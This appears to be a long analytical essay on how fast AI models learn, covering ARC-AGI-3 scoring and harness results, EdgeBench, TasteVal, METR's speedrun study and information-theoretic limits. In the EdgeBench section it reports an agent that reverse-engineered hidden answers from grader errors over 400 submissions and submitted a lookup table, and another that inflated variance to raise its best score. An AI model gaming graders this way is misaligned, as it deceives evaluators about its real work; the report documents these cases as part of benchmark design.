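Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models and keeps the other 55 for its own competition. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are much harder than the public ones and work differently.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at each game they played, typically lasting seven or eight minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the about ten people who played it finished every level.

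ARC Prize therefore calls the games "100% solvable by humans", but in its records for the public games, players finished in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest.

### How the score works

For each level a player completes, the score is

(h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. In its official tests the foundation saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline, so this model would in fact be stuck after 50 actions and score nothing. The lowest score for completing a level is then (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%.

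Later levels count for more, with the sixth worth six times as much as the first. A player who can't finish a level scores zero on it and can't go on to the next. In a game with six levels, someone who matches the baseline on the first five and fails the last scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 21, or 71%. The overall score is the average across all games.

At the March launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April the foundation replaced it with the median player among those who completed the level, partly because luck could affect the results. On at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution, and players had no way of knowing this in advance. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% so that players could make up for a slow level,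 though the maximum for a whole game is 100%.

ARC Prize says the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. They raise scores more for a model that plays nearly as well as people. For example, if the second-best player took 10 actions on a level and the median player took 15, a model that took 15 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

A score of 100% is still well above what an average person gets, because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. *momom2's shortform*, a comment on the benchmark's design, puts the figure between 40% and 80%.

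momom2 also objects to squaring the ratio. Together with the extra weight on late levels, it pushes anything worse than human play towards zero, while the cap hides anything better, so the score is close to a pass or a fail. The foundation's defence is that without squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. Squaring may be reasonable for ranking models, but it makes the score a poor measure of learning speed. A model could score 29% on a six-level game by matching people on the first three levels and then getting stuck, or by finishing every level with almost twice as many actions as they took. The action counts themselves are more useful.

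### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The table shows how quickly that changed on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the standard-harness scores from July onwards, and most of the last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

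| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 65.1% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 70.3% | 100% |

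The best models from three companies now score so close to the maximum in the second harness that their scores barely distinguish them. Smaller and cheaper models still score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 2.8%, and Grok 4.7, from September, scored 10%.

### Remembering between moves

The standard harness carries a model's visible reply over to its next turn, but not its private reasoning. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July, it found that the model had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the record could hold no more than about 42 screens.

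OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

The foundation had resisted special harnesses because people can build their own solutions into them. In an early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. After OpenAI's result, Chollet said he still rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of set-up.

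The difference was even larger for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the harness that preserved its reasoning and summarised long histories, they ranged from 96.7%, at the lowest effort setting, to 99.9%. Astra's lower scores in the standard harness were therefore mostly due to a lack of memory. People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the second harness is a fairer comparison with them.

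In that harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

### Working out the rules

Astra's notes in the standard harness partly show how it learned. It described each game in a compact shorthand that it invented as it played, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. In a game with sliding parts, for example, one line listed each part's length, and another gave the order in which to extend and retract the parts. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, writing equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

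ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness, described in *PRO-LONG* (2026), that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It added rules for combat, then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the screen. Astra's reasoning is hidden in the runs that scored nearly 100%, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it worked the same way in those runs.

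These programs are world models, like the one EfficientZero V2 learns for each Atari game, but Astra writes them in a few lines without changing its weights. It needs so few moves partly because it already has the concepts of a wall, a guard and a key. Each move also returns a whole screen, which can carry up to 16,384 bits (4,096 cells at 4 bits each), whereas a final win or loss carries at most one bit. Most of the screen stays the same from move to move, so the useful information is much less than that, but a single unexpected change can eliminate many possible rules.

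Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that makes a model work in this way, and then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. The model goes through four steps:

1. It writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program, and the model corrects any wrong predictions.
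3. The model searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that wins or that would test an uncertain rule. This uses up no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version of the harness | Score |
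|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for a plan | 59.2% |
| With rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

Stopping after a wrong prediction mattered most. In one game, the model without this step assumed it could use a refuelling station twice, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy. Writing the rules as a program helped most where the model had to consider many arrangements. On a level that involved fitting pieces together, the complete version took 279 actions, while the version that wrote the rules in prose took 1,219.

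Stronger models may not need this much structure. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four harnesses on the public games. The harness with a program and replay checks always scored highest, sometimes only narrowly, but switching to a better model often helped more than changing the harness. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with only a written description of the rules, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, though it could still run short pieces of code. Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so the result may not carry over to new games.

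A model can also win without getting every rule exactly right. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed two levels so that nobody could win within the number of actions allowed, and asked models to show this. Astra's answer for the fewest actions needed to win one of the levels was 22, but the correct number was 19.

### Why models failed or played like people

ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern" in how leading models play. A model that understands how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as people do, and one that doesn't makes no progress. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even a model that could finish a game would need far more exploration than a person.

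The failures of earlier models help explain this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it should aim the container before pouring to copy a pattern shown on the screen.

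Prior knowledge sometimes misled the models, as it misled the players in Dubey and colleagues' study who walked straight to the princess. GPT-5.5 misidentified one game as Breakout and wasted moves playing it that way. The models could also win a level despite misinterpreting its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on what a click actually did, and the model never recovered.

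A model with the wrong rule can waste any number of moves, because each new plan relies on the same mistake. Once it has the right rule, it can work out most of the remaining moves in its reasoning, which doesn't add to its move count. On most levels, a model therefore wastes either very few moves or very many.

The scoring exaggerates the jump. Suppose a game has seven levels, and a model finishes every level it understands as efficiently as a human. If it has a 20% chance of understanding each level it reaches, its expected score is about 1%. That score rises to 7% with a 50% chance, 60% with a 90% chance and 95% with a 99% chance. The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% could therefore reflect a steadier improvement in how often models understand a new level.

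The pattern also fits levels better than whole games. Pan and colleagues list Astra's results on the 25 public games in the standard harness. It scored 100% on ten of them and averaged 68.3% overall, so it averaged about 47% on the other fifteen. Many of those games must have fallen between failure and human efficiency.

### A twofold advantage and the minimum number of actions

Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, which makes it about twice as sample-efficient. That is a real advantage, but two people can differ by as much.

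The test also can't reveal a much larger advantage, because even a player who knows all the rules needs some minimum number of actions to finish a level. The work by Pan and colleagues gives an idea of that minimum. Their system learned the public games, then finished all 183 levels in 7,448 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. A player who already knew the rules could therefore do at least 2.3 times better than people, and somewhat more if shorter solutions exist. (The system itself was not a fast learner. Including exploration and other sessions, it used 24,604 actions, 44% more than the baseline.)

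The human baseline averages 94 actions per level. A player a thousand times more efficient would have to finish a level in about a tenth of one action. Even a player ten times more efficient would have to finish in about nine actions, while Pan and colleagues' winning runs averaged 41.

Subtracting the moves that any player would need would give a better measure of learning speed. Suppose a person finishes a level in 94 actions and a machine in 45. If the shortest solution takes 40, the person used 54 actions on learning the game and making mistakes, and the machine used only 5, about eleven times fewer. If the shortest solution takes 30, the figures are 64 and 15, and the ratio is only about four. The machine's advantage in learning the rules could therefore be much larger than the twofold difference in total actions, but its size depends heavily on the length of the shortest solution. The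 foundation already estimates this length for each game, so it could make the comparison. The result would still be approximate, because a single move can both test a rule and bring the player closer to winning.

### What Astra already knew

The designers left out words and familiar pictures. This made a model's training on text less useful, but it couldn't remove the benefit of practice on similar puzzles.

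They have reason to worry about such practice. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that leading models had probably trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in the foundation's two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle without being told the code. The public ARC-AGI-3 games had been available for over five months when Astra came out, and anyone can generate similar ones. Practice could explain part of the rise in scores, but it is less likely to explain all of it, because the private games were designed to differ from the public ones.

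Astra also does well on other unfamiliar games. The games in DiG-bench consist of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player has to discover the rules and how to win with few lives. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra, at maximum effort, won 19 of the 21 public games in a basic harness and all 21 in their own harness. On MazeBench, which takes tens of thousands of moves, Astra with the same harness matched the median of the top 50 human players. Both results are evidence that Astra had learned more than how to play ARC-AGI-3.

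All the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, meaning the same move in the same position always has the same result. A learner can therefore settle many questions with a single trial, which is rarely possible with a patient, a market or a new employee. Each game also has a fixed goal and a definite end. ARC Prize considers Astra's result a major milestone but does not call it artificial general intelligence, partly because the games are much simpler than the real world.

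### The price of a game

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, so Astra cost 27 times as much. Cost per finished game is a somewhat fairer comparison, because Astra finished nearly every game it tried. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35, including a $5 bonus, and Astra was only about ten times as expensive. Most of the testers' pay is for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

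Other systems are much cheaper. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Rodionov reports a score of 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 a game, close to what the human testers were paid. Those games are easier than those in Astra's official test, but the result suggests that learning this quickly doesn't have to be expensive.

The published results include less information about time. According to ARC Prize, Astra ran about 3.7 times faster when it could keep its reasoning than when it couldn't, but this is a comparison between two harnesses and doesn't measure the model's speed against a person's.

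## Whether learning speed is rising in day-long tasks and research

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes, but skilled work often takes days. Two benchmarks from 2026 track models' progress on work of that length, and both have produced estimates that the best models' learning speed has recently doubled about every three months. One estimate measures progress against elapsed time and is based on 18 tasks. The other measures how much computing a researcher's experiments use, which is closer to sample efficiency, but it is based on only eight tasks.

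### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces 134 tasks that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours. The team works at ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's parent company. Science and machine learning account for 39 of the tasks and software for 36. The rest cover optimisation problems, professional work such as finance and law, machine-checked mathematics, and games. Human experts spent a recorded average of 57 hours on each task.

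An agent works in a sealed environment where it can run its own tests. It can also submit its work to a hidden grader, which returns a score and often some detail, such as which tests failed. The team also grades the work at fixed intervals to track progress between submissions, but doesn't show the agent those results.

In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from raw detector data. Its first working version scored 42.8 out of 100. It submitted 224 versions over 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its score rose most in the fifth hour, after the grader's breakdown showed that it was losing most of its marks on the speed and separation of the two orbiting objects. The agent adjusted only the objects' masses, which raised that part of the score from 64 to 89. Its final overall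 score was 67.0.

Detailed feedback can also teach an agent to cheat. During development of a fluid-flow task, an agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from the errors the grader reported. It then scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best physics-based attempt scored 0.165. The team revised or dropped the tasks where it found such tricks.

### The learning curve

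Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on each task and averaged each model's best score so far over all the tasks. The averages closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S(t) is the average score at that time, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, and t_mid is the time the model takes to reach half of S_max. The higher the exponent β, the more of the improvement happens close to t_mid.

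Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Fitting the curve to those three scores gives a ceiling of about 54, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The curve predicts a score of 51.3 at 12 hours, exactly what the model achieved. It also predicts about 53.7 after 60 hours, so working five times as long would add only 2.4 points.

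The team could forecast the second half of a 12-hour run from the first 6.5 hours with a typical error of less than a point. The same formula fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks.

The close fit is partly expected, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging 134 such scores smooths out the jumps in each. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. A typical error of 0.72 points does rule out a constant gain for each doubling of time.

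### Why progress might follow this curve

The team derives the formula from the idea that solving one part of a task makes other parts easier. For example, getting a program to run makes it possible to find its bugs.

Suppose a task consists of many small pieces, each worth part of the score, and let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned. Each solved piece helps with the unsolved pieces connected to it, so progress depends on the number of connections between solved and unsolved pieces. If the connections are spread evenly enough, that number is proportional to x(1 − x), and

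dx/du = βx(1 − x)

where u measures how far the agent has got into the harder parts of the task. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve.

To bring in time, the team assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by the same factor. If that factor is ten, an agent that needs an hour for one level needs ten hours for the next and 100 for the one after. The difficulty it can reach therefore grows with the logarithm of time, so u = log(t ÷ t_mid). Solving the equation gives

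log(x ÷ (1 − x)) = β log(t ÷ t_mid)

Rearranging this for x and multiplying by S_max gives the learning curve.

The derivation describes a plausible mechanism, but the data don't confirm it. An average over many tasks follows the same formula only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, and the six kinds of task produced visibly different curves. A similar S-shape could also arise if the pieces didn't help each other at all but varied widely in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations, and they prefer theirs because it fits how the agents seem to work.

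### Learning compared with repeated attempts

A best-so-far score can also rise through luck, because an agent that tries often enough will sometimes do well. In an early version of a task based on the game NetHack, an agent deliberately made its results more variable. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484.

To measure how much luck contributes, the team ran Opus 4.8 on each of 17 tasks both for 12 continuous hours and in six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased between attempts and only the best result kept. It averaged 43.0 in the continuous runs and 36.1 in the separate attempts, so the agent gained 6.9 points from carrying something forward.

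The agent carried forward unfinished work as well as lessons. If a program takes five hours to write, six separate two-hour attempts will fail however quickly the agent learns. A better control would erase the work but keep the agent's notes on what it had learned.

The team also tested how much an agent can carry forward in files. They repeatedly started a new agent with an empty input but gave it access to the same files, progress notes and the grader's feedback. Over 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the restarts and 42.6 in a single continuing session, so restarting did not lower its average score. GPT-5.4 also did slightly better with the restarts.

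A longer input still helped Opus 4.8. The team compared two versions on 42 tasks. One could hold a million tokens, and the other could hold 200,000 before the software condensed the history. Both could keep files. The million-token version was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after 12 hours, so files and summaries didn't fully replace having the history in the input.

### The three-month doubling

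Newer models also start with more knowledge, so a higher score doesn't prove that they learn faster. Zhu and colleagues therefore picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts earned similar scores, averaging about 7 points out of 100. They defined learning speed as the average number of points a model gained in two hours.

This gain rose about eightfold, or three doublings, in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Those two models alone imply a doubling every 74 days, or 2.4 months. The team estimated a doubling time of about three months by fitting a line to the top two models at each date.

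More frequent submissions explain only part of the increase. Newer GPT models submitted more often, but newer models from other companies didn't. A larger share of the later models' submissions also improved on their previous best.

However, a larger gain in two hours doesn't by itself show faster learning, because a higher ceiling can also produce it. As an invented example, take the learning curve with β set to 1. If the ceiling is 80 and the midpoint falls from 38 hours to 3, the score after two hours rises from 4 to 32, an eightfold gain from learning nearly 13 times faster. If the midpoint instead stays at two hours and the ceiling rises from 8 to 64, the score also rises from 4 to 32, but the model takes just as long as before to get halfway to its ceiling.

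### Extending the trend

If learning speed doubles every three months, it takes 3 × log₂(F) months to rise by a factor of F. A hundredfold increase would take about 20 months and a thousandfold increase about 30. Counting from GPT-5.5's release, learning speed would reach those levels in December 2027 and October 2028. At the faster rate of one doubling every 2.4 months, the increases would take about 16 and 24 months.

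These would be multiples of GPT-5.5's speed, and *EdgeBench* doesn't show how that speed compares with a person's. Zhu and colleagues recorded how many hours experts needed for the tasks, but not how the experts' scores rose over that time. They cite one earlier comparison, on a coding contest, in which agents' scores levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving.

The score also has a maximum, so a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. The measure could therefore rise a hundredfold only if GPT-5.5 had gained less than one point in two hours. It must have gained far more, since it averaged 36.8 points after two hours across all 134 tasks. If it gained 30 points on the 18 tasks, the measure can only triple, and at the current rate it would do so in about five months.

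Researchers could avoid the maximum by measuring how long each model takes to reach a fixed score. A thousandfold speedup would then cut two hours of work to 7.2 seconds, less time than many programs take to run once.

The trend also rests on only seven months of results from 18 tasks, which is a weak basis for a forecast 20 or 30 months ahead, especially because the starting point was low. According to Zhu and colleagues, the leading systems became capable of long unattended runs only around September 2025. Going from barely managing two hours of independent work to doing it reliably is a one-time improvement that could multiply the gain several times.

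The measurement also tracks learning over time rather than per unit of experience. A model that writes twice as fast, or runs on less crowded servers, can try more things in two hours even if it learns no more from each one. The result is therefore evidence about how fast models learn in elapsed time, and only indirectly about their sample efficiency.

### Getting more from each experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) come closer to measuring experience. They compare how well models and people choose experiments and learn from the results in eight machine-learning projects. In a similar project, which they published as an example but didn't use, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, aiming to give a small model the lowest possible prediction error on clean text. A sensible first experiment might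 take an equal amount from each language as a baseline for later choices.

Jaffe and Sherburn kept as much as possible the same for people and models:

- The researcher only describes experiments and reads reports on the results. Claude Opus 4.8 always writes and runs the code, without knowing whether a person or a model is in charge.
- Everyone has one Nvidia H100 processor and may use it for 40 hours, running one experiment at a time, within 120 hours overall.
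- Everyone works with the same data and sees the same kind of score after each submission. A separate hidden test decides the final result.

They put no limit on how much a model thinks between experiments, other than the 120 hours.

The 24 experts recruited for the study had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each got 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each project. The human baseline was the best attempt, while each model's result is an average over six runs, so the comparison is demanding for the models.

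The main measure, efficiency, is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's efficiency is 2. If the model never matches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's own final score. For example, a model that takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in four has an efficiency of 0.1.

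| Researcher | Efficiency with experiments | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 could therefore match the best expert's result with about 17 hours of processor time instead of 40. That is close to the twofold advantage Astra had in ARC-AGI-3, but over the best of several experts instead of the median member of the public. The figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 include 1, so those two models may be no more efficient than the best experts. (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight projects, but leaving that project out for everyone hardly changed the results.)

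Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026, though nobody has shown that the two changes are connected. Final scores did not accelerate and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones did, but they don't get far beyond it. Opus 5.5's result was only 14% better than the expert's.

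If a model starts out 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert and that ratio doubles every three months, the ratio would reach 100 in about 16 months and 1,000 in about 26. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone widens those forecasts to 9–27 months and 15–44 months. Processing time also limits the ratio. To be 1,000 times as efficient on a project that took the expert 40 hours, a model would have to finish it in 2.4 minutes of processor time. If the project requires training a model for an hour, even a perfect researcher can't be more than 40 times as efficient as the expert.

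### How the models save experiments

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, while the best experts proposed 49. Models may do more in each experiment, so these counts don't show that Opus 5.5 needed half as much evidence. Fable 5.1, for example, often combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Processor time is a fairer measure of how much experience each researcher used.

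Some of the improvement may come from more thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It read more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance which results would make it stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%. If the gain is real, computing replaced some experience, as it does with the imagined moves of EfficientZero V2.

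Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, and a researcher can skip an experiment whose result is predictable. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between a forecast that repeats the previous score and the most accurate forecast that random variation allows.

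People still handled random variation better than Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much the score changed between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement.

### How far the research result extends

Each project has a fast, reliable score, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to work out for themselves what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four projects and told the models only that a hidden score existed, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The human baseline came from experts who could see their scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people who couldn't. With only four projects, the drop could also be due to chance.

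None of the 540 final model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. About 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed a known method structurally. The experts' submissions contained no truly new components either. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent much, so this part of the test can't show whether models fall behind people on more original work.

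*TasteVal* also doesn't test how well a learner chooses problems. A learner that needs fewer experiments to answer a given question could still waste years on the wrong one. Even experienced people often disagree about which research is worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

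### Five attempts at unusual problems

Some other tests show slower progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found that progress had sped up on three: a general index, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's measure of how long a software task models can complete. The speedup came from models trained to reason at length before answering, which improved two to three times as fast as models without such training.

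The exception was WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that strictly limits experience. Models may be improving faster on tasks they can try many times than on tasks where they have to learn from a few attempts.

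Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that companies haven't trained their models for this kind of test. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend. Tight token limits can also hide progress. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

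*TasteVal* also limits experience, and it shows a clear acceleration, but only from December 2025. Epoch AI published its analysis in April 2026, when only a few months of data from this period existed. The analysis is therefore evidence against an early, general rise in sample efficiency, but it is weak evidence about the second half of 2026 and can't show whether later models such as Opus 5.5 and Astra have broken the WeirdML trend.

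### When people become the better buy

METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as quickly as possible. The speedrun is a much harder test of improvement than *TasteVal* because contestants had already found most of the easy gains. According to The Decoder's report on the study, 82 successive records had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR noted that by April 2026, AI agents had made four recent contributions.

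METR measures the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value only below that budget. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a 1% training speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. An agent that makes training 1.3% faster and then stops improving would therefore have a horizon of about $3,250, the amount people would need to spend to achieve the same speedup.

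The agents started from the 78th record and could spend about $10,000 each. Their horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder reports real improvements of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8. For comparison, it puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000.

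METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them, which would explain why running an agent twice doesn't produce twice the gain. In another note from July, METR says that agents' returns also flatten sooner than people's on most tasks, but that this could change. The horizon also depends on a rough estimate of human costs, and it covers only agents working alone. A person who uses an agent well might do better than a person or an agent alone.

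Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending for four of their projects, and Opus 5.5, a newer model, did better than the human researchers at lower cost throughout. The curves never crossed within the budgets they tested, so Opus 5.5 had no expenditure horizon on those projects. Over the whole benchmark, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in pay. Unlike METR's speedrun, though, these projects hadn't already been through dozens of rounds of improvement, so Opus 5.5 might not do as well on the speedrun.

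Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unattended runs on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to improve the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights in training. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the best human result, and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%.

These results don't compare learning speeds directly, because they are each model's best and the runs differed greatly in length. The models' training data may also have included some of the human solutions, a problem METR warns about for its own contest. But Fable 5 didn't level off as quickly as METR's agents did. It had closed 41% of the gap after one day and twice that by the end of its 8.7-day run. No model reached the human record.

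## What learning a hundred or a thousand times faster would require

If the recent trend in *TasteVal* continued, in about two years a model would be a thousand times as efficient with experiments as the best expert. Such a trend can't continue indefinitely, because every skill takes some minimum amount of information to learn. How far a machine could surpass people depends on how close people already are to that minimum.

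### How much information a skill takes

Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among M equally likely ones, and learns about it only through yes-or-no answers. After k answers it has received one of 2ᵏ possible sequences, and each sequence can point to only one rule. To be sure of finding the right rule, it therefore needs

k ≥ log₂ M

answers. For a million rules, k is 20, because 2¹⁹ is about 524,000 and 2²⁰ is just over a million. If a person takes 200 answers, a machine with the same starting knowledge can do at most ten times better. A thousandfold gain is possible only if the person takes 20,000.

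The same reasoning works for richer experience. If a learner lacks K bits and each piece of experience contains at most c useful bits, it needs at least K ÷ c pieces. A person who takes N pieces can therefore be at most

N × c ÷ K

times less efficient than the best possible learner. In the invented card game, the person lacked 100 bits and each hand contained 5, so 20 hands were already the minimum. A faster learner would have to know more about card games beforehand, or get more out of a hand by, for example, seeing everyone's cards at the end.

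Random errors raise the minimum number of answers a learner needs. If each answer is wrong with probability p, it carries only 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the formula used earlier for success-or-failure results. Finding one rule among a million takes at least 38 answers when one in ten is wrong, and about 690 when four in ten are wrong. Much of what people learn at work is this noisy, because a good decision about a patient or an investment can still turn out badly. A better learner would waste fewer of those results, but it would still need the minimum number.

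### Choosing what to observe

A learner that chooses what to observe can need far fewer observations. Suppose a part breaks above a certain load, somewhere between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to find that load to within 0.001. After n tests at random loads, the gap between the highest load that held and the lowest that broke averages about 2/n, or 0.002 after a thousand tests. The midpoint of the gap is then within 0.001 of the breaking load about 86% of the time.

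An engineer who keeps halving the range, as in the search for the lowest working dose, needs only ten tests, about a hundredth as many as with random testing. The saving grows with the precision required. Finding the load to within a millionth takes about a million random tests, but only 20 if each test halves the range.

Choosing what to test doesn't always help this much. If one of a million boxes contains a coin and the learner can open only one box at a time, each empty box rules out only one possibility, so the search takes about half a million tries on average, whatever order the learner chooses. Halving works for the breaking load because each test can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, but no test can start until the previous one has finished.

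People also choose what to observe, so a machine gains an advantage only where they choose badly. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random. As a child, he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit because he liked the sound it made. Branwen concludes that good choices probably don't explain why children learn quickly. If he is right, a machine that chose well could need much less experience than a child. Its advantage over a careful expert would be smaller, though nobody knows how close the experts in *TasteVal* came to the best possible choices.

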